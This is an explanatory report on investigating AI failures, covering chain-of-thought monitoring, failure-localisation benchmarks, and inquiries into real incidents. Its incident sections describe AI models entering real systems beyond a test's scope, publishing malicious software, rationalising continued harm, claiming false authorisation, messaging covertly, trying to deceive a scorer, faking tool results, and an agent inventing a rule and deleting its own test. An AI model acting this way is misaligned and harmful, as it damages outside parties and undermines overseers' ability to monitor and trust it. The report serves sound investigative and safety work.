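| Chen and colleagues, 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | A hint | 25% |
| Chen and colleagues, 2025 | DeepSeek R1 | A hint | 39% |
| Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | A reward for even numbers | Never |
| Google, 2026 | Experimental model, start of training | Its own shortcuts | 88.8% |
| Google, 2026 | Same model, end of training | Its own shortcuts | 63.6% |

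### Newer models write down less

Models can now do more without writing out their reasoning. Anthropic has reported this of Claude Mythos 5.2, and the public evidence is most detailed for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on the model, quotes and discusses tests by OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute estimated that, with its written reasoning switched off, Astra could solve maths problems that take a person about 30 minutes. The commentary puts the figure expected from general progress alone at five to nine minutes. The institute had little time for testing and warned that some of the problems might have appeared in Astra's training, which would inflate the result.

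Astra also has more control over its written reasoning than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI gave the models instructions about the form of their reasoning, Astra followed them in 60.9% of medium-length chains of thought, compared with 16.1% for Sol. This control makes the written reasoning weaker evidence of how the model reached its answer.

Researchers disagree about the cause of the decline. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* reports that Tomek Korbak, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, attributed it to the model's greater intelligence, not to changes in its design. One such change is recurrent depth, in which a network passes its activations through some of the same layers repeatedly, so it does more computation between written words. OpenAI says that Astra uses little of it. *Astra is hard to monitor* argues that the drop is too large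 for greater ability alone to explain. If Korbak is right, the problem is harder to fix, because more capable models will tend to have it.

This could remove the most useful lines from the heating model's log. If the top-floor sensor reads 24 °C while every other room is at 15 °C, an older model might write that the readings conflict and that it will use the highest one. A newer model might close the valve without mentioning the conflict. The investigator then can't tell whether the model missed the conflict or detected it and chose badly. A missed conflict calls for a check on implausible readings, while a bad choice calls for a clearer instruction about which reading to use.

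### Why written reasoning is still the best place to start

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains why written reasoning can be informative even if models do not always report their reasons. A language model can do only a limited number of steps in sequence before it produces its next word. To carry out a longer calculation, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back. On a hard enough task, the written reasoning is therefore part of the computation, and leaving out a necessary step would spoil the result.

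OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports no evidence that the model can hide reasoning inside ordinary, unrelated text. When an agent fails at a long task, after planning and revising its plan over many steps, there should therefore still be written reasoning to examine, but a single quick decision, such as closing a valve, may leave none.

Written reasoning has also performed well against the alternatives. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025), one language model looked for cheating by another on programming tasks. It caught 95% of the main kinds of cheating when it could read the chain of thought, and 60% when it saw only the actions. That model predates Astra by more than a year, so the gap may be smaller now. The DeepMind team that investigated Gemini's resistance to shutdown also got its explanation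 from the chain of thought, then confirmed it by changing the prompt. No tool for reading activations has a comparable record, and most outside investigators couldn't use one because companies rarely give them access to a commercial model's activations.

This advantage may not last. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has written that "our ability to rely on CoT [chain-of-thought] monitoring is progressively diminishing". OpenAI says it won't accept further loss of this ability beyond a certain limit, but hasn't said what the limit is. TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) notes that Pachocki, Korbak and other researchers asked developers in 2025 to measure and publish how readable their models' reasoning was.

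An investigator can still use the chain of thought to list possible causes, then test each one by changing it and rerunning the model. If correcting the top-floor reading keeps the valve open, the reading affected the output, whether or not it appeared in the chain of thought. She should repeat each run several times, because a language model can give different answers to the same input.

The rerun also has to look real, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently from how it did on the night of the failure. Anthropic found signs in Opus 4.6's activations that it recognised 26% of the problems in a popular programming benchmark as tests, compared with less than 1% of real conversations. These signs tended to become rarer when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote test prompts to resemble ordinary requests. The safest input for the heating model is therefore Sunday's log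 with only the suspect reading changed.

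## How well can software locate the step at which a system went wrong?

An investigator who suspects one sensor reading can change it and rerun the heating model. But if the supplier built the controller from several agents, and they took thirty steps on Sunday before the valve closed, the error could be in any of them. Finding the component and step responsible is called failure localisation. Researchers have been testing whether a language model, which they call a judge in this role, can do it by reading the trace.

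### The step after which failure was inevitable

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, define the decisive step as the earliest one after which the run could no longer succeed. To find it, keep the first t steps as they were and consider every way the system could have continued. If all of them end in failure, failure was inevitable at step t, and the decisive step t\* is the smallest such t:

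t\* = min { t : every feasible continuation of steps 1 to t fails }.

The responsible component is the one that acted at that step.

In the following run, one agent gets a fact wrong and another should catch it. The weather service has forecast a minimum of −11 °C.

| Step | Agent | What it did | Could the run still succeed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planner | Asked for tonight's minimum temperature | Yes |
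| 2 | Weather agent | Reported 11 °C, losing the minus sign | Yes, if the checker caught it |
| 3 | Planner | Proposed closing the valve | Yes, if the checker caught it |
| 4 | Checker | Approved the plan without opening the forecast | No |
| 5 | Valve agent | Closed the valve | No |

The weather agent made the first mistake, but the decisive step is step 4. The checker was supposed to compare the plan with the forecast, so until then the system could still have recovered.

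This depends on what counts as a feasible continuation. The valve agent could have looked up the forecast itself and refused to act. If that counts, failure was not inevitable until step 5. Chen and colleagues count a recovery only if it was some later component's job to make it. If nobody has written down what each agent is supposed to check, two investigators could reasonably blame different steps.

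Under an earlier definition, the weather agent is at fault. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines a mistake as decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success. If several mistakes qualify, the paper uses the earliest, which here is the lost minus sign. This definition is close to the usual meaning of a root cause, and *DCFA* (2026) still uses it.

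Both answers are useful for repairs. Fixing the weather agent prevents this particular error, while a fixed checker may also catch other agents' errors. Checkers do seem to deserve attention, because researchers at IBM and UC Berkeley annotated 310 runs in which agents worked on cloud operations problems and found that incorrect verification was the strongest predictor of failure.

### Judging from outputs alone

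Zhang and colleagues built Who&When, the first benchmark for this task. It contains 184 failures from 127 agent systems, which were trying to answer questions requiring web searches, files and calculations. For each failure, three experts labelled the responsible agent and the decisive step.

The researchers then used GPT-4o as the judge in three ways. It read the whole log at once, read one step at a time and stopped at the first mistake, or repeatedly chose which half of the log contained the mistake. Reading the whole log at once was best for naming the agent (53.5% correct), while reading step by step was best for naming the step (14.2% correct).

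Random guessing, averaged over the same conditions, would identify the right agent 20.6% of the time and the right step 11.6% of the time. By that comparison, GPT-4o was fairly good at identifying which agent had failed but showed little ability to identify the step. On logs of 93 to 130 steps, accuracy at finding the exact step fell to nearly zero for all three methods. Getting within five steps of the right one is easier, and the method that read the whole log at once did so in 43% of the runs from the one hand-built system in the set.

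The judgements were more useful when combined across many failures. In that hand-built system, all three methods correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the most frequent source of failure. This would help an engineer decide which agent to improve first, but it would not help an investigator explain a single failure.

### Full traces and reruns

Who&When records what each agent produced, but not what it received. In the heating example, the outputs would show that the checker approved the plan, but not whether it had access to the forecast. If it did not, blaming the checker would be unfair. Chen and colleagues found that at least 21% of the Who&When cases cannot be settled reliably from outputs alone.

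The TraceElephant benchmark has 220 failed runs from three agent systems, including each component's inputs, instructions and tool results. Its main judge was an agent based on GPT-4o that could look up any step.

| What the judge could use | Right component | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Full trace | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Full trace and reruns | 66.7% | 33.3% |

Most of the improvement came from the extra records, particularly the inputs. Designers decide what a system records, and an incomplete trace can make a failure much harder to locate. The judge also had the correct answer to the task, or the test results for programming tasks. Without them, its accuracy with a full trace fell to 59.1% for components and 26.1% for steps. The building's investigator knows that the valve should have stayed open, but software that has to diagnose itself during the night may not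 have that information.

Reruns added only three percentage points for steps, even though a rerun can test a cause directly. The method was a limited form of resampling. The judge proposed up to three suspect steps and predicted what should have happened at each. The system then replayed the run up to a suspect step, edited that step's input to steer it away from the mistake, and monitored the next three steps.

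Chen and colleagues did not continue their reruns to the end because many runs failed for deeper reasons even after a correction. Their check therefore shows whether behaviour improved locally, not whether the task would have succeeded. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) acknowledges that a judge that reads a log without any rerun only approximates the counterfactual test in the definition.

*ProbeAgent* (2026) collects 1,244 explained failures from 22 agent configurations and tests explanations by turning them into new tasks. If a judge thinks that the checker approves plans without opening the forecast, a new task could give the checker another plan with an obviously wrong temperature. Such a test can refute an explanation, so it is more informative than a second judge's opinion. If the checker fails again, the test establishes a recurring fault, but that fault may not be what closed the valve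 on Sunday.

Mistakes made early are the hardest to find. For Magentic-One, one of the three systems in TraceElephant, the judge found 52% of the decisive steps that occurred in the last third of a run, but only 8% of those in the first third. Most of that system's decisive steps come early, when it plans the task. *Failure as a Process* (2026) found a similar pattern in 1,794 runs by coding agents, where failures typically began early and often stayed hidden until the agent could no longer recover.

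### How current models do

*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested models much newer than GPT-4o on Who&When cases in October. The short runs average nine steps and the long ones 29.

| Judge | Short runs: agent | Short runs: step | Long runs: agent | Long runs: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62% | 51% | 57% | 25% |
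| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65% | 52% | 68% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57% | 43% | 68% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62% | 46% | 79% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 67% | 51% | 82% | 36% |

Software has become better at finding the faulty step in long runs. In 2025, GPT-4o's best result was about 12%, compared with about 4% for guessing. It reached 12% by first naming the agent at fault and then checking only that agent's steps. Opus 5 named the right step in 36% of the long runs, though it named the right agent in 82%. Knowing the agent may still leave many steps to check, because one agent may act many times in a run.

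The differences between the models are much less certain. The published percentages fit test sets of 63 short runs and 28 long ones, so Opus 5 found the right step in 10 long runs and Opus 4.8 in 11. With so few cases, Opus 5's underlying accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 21% to 54%. Larger sets take a lot of work to produce. The three experts spent about 84 hours labelling Who&When, and Barke, Goyal and colleagues labelled 115 failed runs by hand for *AgentRx*.

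The labels are uncertain too. The Who&When experts were unsure about 15% to 30% of their own first answers. For TraceElephant, Chen and colleagues measured agreement before the experts discussed their answers and found 0.72 for components and 0.64 for steps, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Some of a judge's "wrong" answers may therefore be steps that an expert would also have chosen. Zheng and colleagues used the outputs in Who&When, so some of their cases probably have no answer that a judge could work out.

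Even so, 36% is not a good score. Experts with full traces agree with each other far more often than Opus 5 agrees with the labels. An investigator could reasonably use Opus 5 to decide where to look first, but if she relied on its answer alone, she would blame the wrong step more often than the right one.

### A better answer in the activations?

Zheng and colleagues also looked for the failed step in the judge's activations. They ran small open models over each log and recorded the activations, x, at the last word fragment of every step. They then trained a linear probe, which is a weighted sum that gives each step a score:

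s = w · x + b.

Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b so that steps the experts marked as decisive score higher than the others. On a new log, the probe selects the step with the highest score.

The probes did much better than the models' own answers. When asked directly, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 found at most 14% of the failed steps in short runs and 7% in long runs. A probe on the same model found 48% and 29%, not far below Opus 5. Zheng and colleagues call this a "knows-but-won't-say" gap.

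The evidence doesn't fully support that name. Unlike the model answering the question, the probe was trained on labelled failures, so part of the gap between them may come from what the probe learned from the labels. For example, if decisive steps tend to come early, a probe can score well by recognising early steps. Comparing the probe with a formula that uses only a step's position in the log would help separate the two explanations.

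A second experiment is somewhat more persuasive. Attention heads are the parts of a language model that determine which earlier words it draws on. The researchers found heads that usually focused on the failed step, used those heads' votes to pick a step in a new log, and altered the activations to push the model's answer towards that step. This "grafting" raised Qwen's accuracy to 30% on short runs and 11% on long ones. The model's attention evidently carries some usable information about the failure, although the researchers again needed labelled logs to choose the heads. They tried neither method on Opus 5 or GPT-5.6, whose internals outsiders can't access.

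### When the test is wrong

Sometimes a run has no failed step because the agent was right and the test was wrong. AutoFA, an open-source toolkit that NVIDIA released in November 2026, can identify these cases. It sorts failures by recurring cause instead of looking for a single step. Barlark's *AutoFA Asks Why Models Fail. Several Answers Involve Studying for the Test* (2026), an AI-written summary of NVIDIA's announcement, explains that a coding agent reads the failed runs, suggests causes that several share, and writes a small program to detect each one.

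In CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about charts, 11% of the failures came from incorrect reference answers. Across four visual benchmarks, 8% of failures came from defects in the task or the grading. A judge that receives a wrong reference answer will look for a mistake in a run that may not contain one.

Barlark also describes a failure that shows why knowing the cause can be more useful than knowing the step number. The model GLM-5.3 was adding a way to change one character of a text in a scripting language. It invented a rule that negative positions were forbidden, deleted its own test, and then failed the hidden test for negative positions. The invented rule was the earliest mistake, and the model missed a chance to recover when it deleted the test. Invented rules accounted for 9 of the model's 35 failures, a pattern that an engineer would miss by only tracing this failure to a step.

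Reviewers found that AutoFA's descriptions matched the model's behaviour in 78% to 90% of cases, compared with 60% to 69% for a simpler method. But the two methods tied at 75% when NVIDIA pooled the four benchmarks.

Automated judges can also wrongly blame the test. *Verifying the Verifiers* describes AutoTriage, a judge that can run code to decide whether the agent or the task was at fault. With GPT-5.2 Codex, its agreement with human labels was 0.83, compared with 0.93 between the humans. Weaker models too often blamed the task for the agent's mistakes.

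### Faulty components in cloud services

Researchers have studied a related problem in cloud services for longer. A large website may run on hundreds of small programs, called services, and when one fails, others produce errors too. The investigator has to work back from the errors to the service or machine where the trouble began.

The best-known benchmark, OpenRCA, has 335 failures. An answer scores only if it correctly gives every requested element, such as the time, component and reason. LLM Stats' *OpenRCA* lists Claude Opus 4.6 with a score of 34.9%.

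Newer results are much higher, partly because the task is easier. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combined eight public datasets and asked models to name only the faulty component. GPT-6 Astra and two other models ranked the right component first in 74% to 87% of 90 cases when they could investigate freely or received the evidence in one package. These figures should be compared with the 82% for naming an agent rather than the 36% for naming a step.

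The same study tested five agents that other researchers had designed specifically for this task. On three mid-range models, they scored 16% to 53%, while the simple set-ups scored 65% to 77%. The specialised agents fix part of the investigation in advance, which can make them miss the decisive evidence. In one case, a shopping-cart service logged 609 refused connections to the inventory service during the failure, up from 43 before it. One of the specialised agents follows written procedures, and it would miss log evidence like this if the chosen procedure had no step for reading logs.

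The cases need checking first. Bi and colleagues screened 542 cases and rejected 194, including 56 in which neither a model nor an automatic check could find any evidence of the fault in the data. Hu, Liu and Fu (2026) add in *What a Pooled Leaderboard Does Not Say* that a score averaged over several applications does not show which ones a method does well on.

A correct answer can also come from a poor investigation. In about 30% of cases in *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026), GPT-5 named the right cause without collecting the evidence to confirm it. The answer alone would be enough to restart the right service, but it would not convince an accident investigator. *OpenRCA 2.0* (Fang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) labels the whole path from the planted fault to the visible symptom, so that researchers can check the reasoning as well as the answer.

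The components in these cloud cases are services, containers and computers, so the right answer is never a drifted sensor or a jammed valve. LEMMA-RCA, one of the eight datasets, also covers faults in water treatment and water distribution systems, which are closer to a building's systems because they have physical sensors and actuators. Bi and colleagues used only its cloud cases, so the high scores they report don't show how well the same models would do in a building.

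Scores may be lower there. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) tested models on faults planted in agent systems. Detectors found up to 25 of 25 broken tools, which produce errors. Bad data in a normal-looking trace was much harder to recognise, and so were requests sent to the wrong tool, because spotting them requires knowing which tool was correct. DeepSeek-v4-pro, the strongest model in the test, identified both the type and the location of the fault in 22% of cases.

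An example of normal behaviour helped with some faults, raising one small model's detection of slow tools by 35 percentage points. For the office building, a comparable example would be the top-floor sensor's readings from earlier winter weekends, when an empty room did not stay at 24 °C.

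## What could investigators establish after a real AI incident?

Investigators of a real incident cannot check their diagnosis against a known answer, as researchers can with a failure localisation benchmark, and may later have to withdraw it. Anthropic withdrew a diagnosis in 2026 and published enough of its evidence for outsiders to understand why.

During cybersecurity tests, four Claude models entered the real systems of outside organisations, although they had been told they had no internet access. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that 15 outside machines installed.

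### Two diagnoses in six weeks

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) came out on 30 July, six days after staff identified the first three incidents. It described them as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", where a harness is the software that runs a model through a test. According to the report, a misconfiguration had left the tests open to the internet, and the models arguably had good reason to think the real systems they reached were part of the exercise. The main evidence was the models' chains of thought, in which they repeatedly called their surroundings a simulation.

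A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed both the models' behaviour and the set-up, but left open whether the models had knowingly disregarded signs that the systems were real. On 9 September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) gave the full diagnosis. It identifies two faults in the models, which are biased reasoning, or interpreting evidence selectively to justify what the model is already doing, and recklessness, a tendency to keep pursuing the task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic, which had wanted to disclose the incidents quickly, now says it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on Claude's statements.

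The two diagnoses are compatible, since both the misconfiguration and the models' behaviour pass the but-for test. Anthropic thinks the incidents would not have happened in a properly sealed environment, and a model that stopped at the first clear sign of a real system would have done much less harm. But the two diagnoses call for different fixes, because sealing the test environment would not change how the model behaves elsewhere.

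A separate incident supports the later diagnosis. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 also took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 9 of 43 test runs at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). The institute had deliberately enabled internet access, so a misconfiguration cannot explain these actions.

Anthropic also had to revise its account of what happened. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed some runs with internet access. Staff found the fourth incident in August, while assembling records for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They then searched about 481 million transcripts, with Claude reviewing the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found nothing else as serious.

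### Reading the reasoning

The investigators mainly read what each model did alongside the reasoning it wrote. Early in its run of almost 1,900 actions, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the software on the real internet would be an attack and not acceptable. It then wrote that it was fairly confident the internet was simulated. When security companies' scanners installed the software, it treated them as scripted actors in the exercise.

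Anthropic says this method is limited because models do not write down everything that influences them. To find out whether Mythos 5 could have recognised the signs of a real system, the investigators showed separate copies of the model each tool result from the run, one at a time, and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. During the run, the model clearly interpreted the evidence as real in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. It described the evidence as part of the simulation in 72% and did not address the question in the other 27%.

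This comparison probably overstates the bias. The copies were answering a direct question, whereas the original model had only made remarks in passing. The copies also saw each result without the earlier context, including the statement that there was no internet access. Given that statement, a model could reasonably mistake a real system for a simulated one. The result does show that Mythos 5 could recognise signs of a real system, so a lack of that ability does not explain why it carried on.

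The gap was smaller for an internal research model, which had spent some time testing whether the internet was real. Its copies judged 66% of the evidence from that period to be real, compared with 31% in the original reasoning. When the investigators replayed the period, the model wrongly concluded in 75% of the replays that it was in a simulation, so the original mistake was not a fluke.

### Asking follow-up questions

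The investigators also cut off transcripts at chosen points and inserted a question, as if somebody had interrupted the test. Shortly after Mythos 5 committed to its plan, it acknowledged possible real-world effects in almost nine out of ten answers. By the time it published the software, it almost never did, although it had seen far more evidence that the internet was real.

The answers depended on the wording of the question. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of ordinary answers and in 27% when the question was described as a private note that operators would not read. When it admitted some chance of harm, the investigators asked why it was continuing. It then withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled back its actions in only 7%. In one exchange, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then called this "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to 2% or less.

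Anthropic argues that when a model gives two contradictory answers, at least one cannot be an honest report of what it believes. It's also possible that the model has no settled belief and composes a new answer each time. The company says its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief.

A model can also withdraw a claim when investigators question it. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but said 75% of the time that it had authorisation to access the system. When the investigators asked who had granted the authorisation, it conceded every time that it had none. This is useful, but it does not show that the model had considered whether it was authorised during the run.

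### Looking at activations

Mythos 5's activations might reveal any unstated doubt that it was in a simulation. The investigators examined them with natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in sentences, and a "template lens", which measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a given word.

Both tools found slight signs of doubt. In sentences that called the environment simulated, the lens detected words such as "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions, compared with 8.2% in similar control text. The model's reasoning explicitly referred to a simulation in 234 actions, and for 44 of these (19%), the autoencoder's description suggested that something was real.

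Anthropic calls this evidence inconclusive on its own. The autoencoders can produce false details, and the lens gives only scores for single words. The descriptions also mentioned rationalisation in 4% of the follow-up answers that the investigators examined. One description read "building a justification for continuing", but the model was writing out an argument that its surroundings were simulated, so the description may just have summarised the text. Investigators could usefully count how often the autoencoder's descriptions label something as real when the model is in a simulation.

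### Editing the evidence and running the model again

Resampling gave the clearest results. The investigators edited a transcript, ran the model onwards from the edit, and used another language model to judge what it did. In Mythos 5's transcript, they added signs that the systems were real at the point just before it committed to publishing the software. The model then said that the target might be real in about 88% of runs, up from about 11%, but it still acted outside the test's boundary in about 45% of runs, the same as before.

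This is a but-for test of the model's stated reason. If Mythos 5 had acted because it was confident it was in a simulation, weakening that confidence should have made it act less often, but it didn't. The belief still mattered to some extent. When the investigators added a line stating outright that the machine was on the public internet, the model abandoned its original route every time, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

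The investigators also inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it read, 55% of the time when it had taken one turn since the reminder, and 40% of the time after three turns. It never stopped without a reminder. Anthropic suspects a "momentum effect", in which the model continues partly because it has already been continuing. This suggests repeating important limits during long agent tasks instead of relying on the opening instructions.

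Resampling also showed that the three models studied in depth had different reasons for carrying on.

| Model | Edit that made little difference | Edit that stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | More signs that the systems were real | A plain statement that the machine was on the public internet |
| Internal research model | None needed: it rarely stopped even after seeing a real company's name | A statement in its own reasoning that the target was real |
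| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the target was an established business | A note from the operator forbidding access |

The research model also gave up every time if it had a clear way to end the task soon after its original target became unavailable. Opus 4.7's behavior depended on permission. An engineer who assumed that all three had made the same mistake would have chosen the wrong fix for at least one.

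The July account presented the research model's behaviour as reassuring because the model stopped on its own after recognising a real company. When the investigators reran the model from that point, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. Anthropic had suggested, with caveats, that more advanced models might respond more appropriately, but it based this on a single run whose outcome now looks unusually favourable.

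Resampling with edits and simulated responses cannot reproduce the original environment exactly. The model may also be continuing bad behaviour already in the transcript, which makes it harder to tell how it would act from a fresh start. The investigators could not check every judgement the grading models made, so they are more confident in comparisons between conditions than in any single percentage.

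Anthropic says it still trusts the written reasoning and the follow-up answers most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. Yet the strongest evidence against the July diagnosis came from tests in which researchers did not assume the model's own account was accurate. The written reasoning also misled one of the company's automated monitors, which flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the reasoning and about 50% when it could not. In OpenAI's earlier tests on programming tasks, by contrast, access to the written reasoning had helped a monitor catch more cheating.

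### What Anthropic could not settle

The investigators found no single root cause in training. They looked for mild forms of biased reasoning, such as arguing that a forbidden shortcut was technically within the rules. Software flagged these in 3.4% of Mythos 5's training episodes early in training and 2.0% late in training. The rate should have risen if training had been consistently rewarding such reasoning.

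They did find a likely contributing cause. Some training exercises reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible instead of getting around a legitimate obstacle. Anthropic had left early versions of these exercises out of the released Mythos 5's training, partly because employees found the model more usable without them. The company later took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through training and trained it on more of these exercises. The copy scored about 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, compared with about 4.1 for the released model. Anthropic now calls leaving the exercises out a mistake. But the released model's training also penalised unnecessary clarifying questions, which could itself discourage a model from checking what it is allowed to do.

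The company was also investigating itself. It chose which experiments to run and has a commercial interest in finding that its newer models behave better. However, its second diagnosis was less favourable to the company than its first, and it released the Mythos 5 transcript so others could check the analysis. It also signed an agreement giving METR wide access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks. METR appears to have published no findings from that inquiry by early December 2026.

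METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assesses part of Anthropic's risk report using only that report. It is not an independent account of the incidents, and Anthropic had the right to veto its publication or redact it, though METR says there were no redactions.

AISI (2026) offers the closest thing to a second opinion, since it investigated Mythos 5's behaviour in its own tests separately from Anthropic. The institute's August paper, which Willison quotes on his blog, had left unclear how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that both inquiries found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested. The inquiries disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved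 training or because the models recognised that they were being tested.

Anthropic's simulations can't fully show what investigators could establish after a real AI incident. Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which was true in these tests.

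### The inquiry at OpenAI

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI brought in two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, for six days in total. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports their findings.

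These investigators were independent of the developer but had fewer methods. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of a research model called HPIM. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident, and said its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators therefore could not ask HPIM follow-up questions or rerun it with edited evidence. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, notes that their 91-page report never mentions activations or interpretability.

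| | Anthropic's inquiry | METR and Redwood's inquiry |
|---|---|---|
| Investigators | The developer's own staff | Outside researchers, using data from the developer |
| Written reasoning | Available | Available, in about 1,300 transcripts |
| Follow-up questions and reruns | Used on the main models | Impossible for the main model |
| Activations | Examined, with weak results | No analysis reported |
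| Causes in training | Studied, with no single root cause found | Outside the agreed scope |

The investigators could still establish a good deal about what happened. Roughly 1,200 agents had found a way to message each other without permission, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The investigators had over 70,000 messages and files to compare with the transcripts. They picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to the action that produced it. From this they concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages.

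The records also suggest a motive for the cheating. Many agents had received tasks that were impossible to complete in the required way, and wrote about wanting to deceive the scoring program, which they believed would read their transcripts to check how they had reached their answers. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, OpenAI had not switched on any such check, so hundreds of agents were trying to get past a check that wasn't running. The investigators couldn't test whether the impossible tasks caused the cheating, because they couldn't give HPIM the same instructions with a solvable task.

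The agents' belief also made the evidence less reliable, because it led some of them to experiment with falsifying their own records. Investigators of the office building's heating can assume that the equipment did not deliberately alter its logs, but here about 7% of the transcripts contained faked tool results. All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests, though they could not rule out having missed subtler ones.

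Most transcripts were too long for the three investigators to read, so they relied heavily on AI analysts, using about $400,000 worth of computing credits that OpenAI provided free. The AI analysts produced more than a thousand pages of analysis. One missed a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another described a disguised malicious change without making clear that it was deceptive. The AI analysts were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind most of the remaining agents in the attack. The investigators saw no sign that the AI analysts had lied, but doubted they would have noticed if they had. They also thought a careful person would have made fewer mistakes but could not have covered so much material in the time.

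The inquiry was also under some pressure from OpenAI, which could remove non-public information from the report. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they worried about discouraging other developers from inviting outsiders in, and that this influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. For deeper investigations, METR would also like experiments that test whether the behaviour changes when parts of the training data are removed. At OpenAI, the investigators got the interviews and most of the transcripts, but could not run the main model or investigate its training. OpenAI says it encrypted the model, so a later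 inquiry could in principle decrypt it and run the missing tests.

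## What must a connected system record so that its failures can be explained?

Investigators depend on whatever a system recorded before it failed. A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, is one of the best-documented failures of a system that turns sensor data into physical action. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car killed a 49-year-old woman pushing a bicycle across the road. The car was a Volvo running experimental software from a division of Uber, with a human operator in the driver's seat.

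### The last six seconds in Tempe

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents without assigning legal blame. Its report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the software did from data Uber provided, including a playback of what the car's sensors had detected. The software based all but the first of its labels for the pedestrian on lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

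| Seconds before impact | Label for the woman | Predicted path or action |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (by radar) | No predicted path |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
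| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; the software recognises an emergency but holds off braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | An alert sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | | The operator takes the wheel |

The sensors detected the woman early enough, but the software never predicted that she would cross. It estimated an object's path from the object's label and earlier positions, but discarded those positions whenever the label changed. It treated any object newly labelled "other" as stationary and predicted that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane.

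When the software finally recognised an emergency, it still could not brake hard for one second. Uber had programmed this delay because false alarms might otherwise cause violent stops. The software did not alert the operator during that second. Afterwards, it could brake hard only if this would prevent the collision altogether, not to make the impact less severe.

No sensor had reported a fault. If the car had stored only sensor readings and brake commands, investigators would have known that it detected something and did not stop, but not why. They found the design fault because the car had also stored its intermediate labels and predicted paths.

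The labels are harder to explain from the records. In one passage of its report, the NTSB says that the software never labelled the woman a pedestrian because she was not at a crosswalk. Elsewhere, it says that the software could identify pedestrians away from crosswalks but did not predict that they would cross there. It remains unclear why the lidar label kept changing, and an explanation of the classifier might have helped.

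The operator told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but its log contained no interactions from the previous 19 minutes. Records from a streaming service showed that her phone had been playing a video throughout the trip. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause and estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react.

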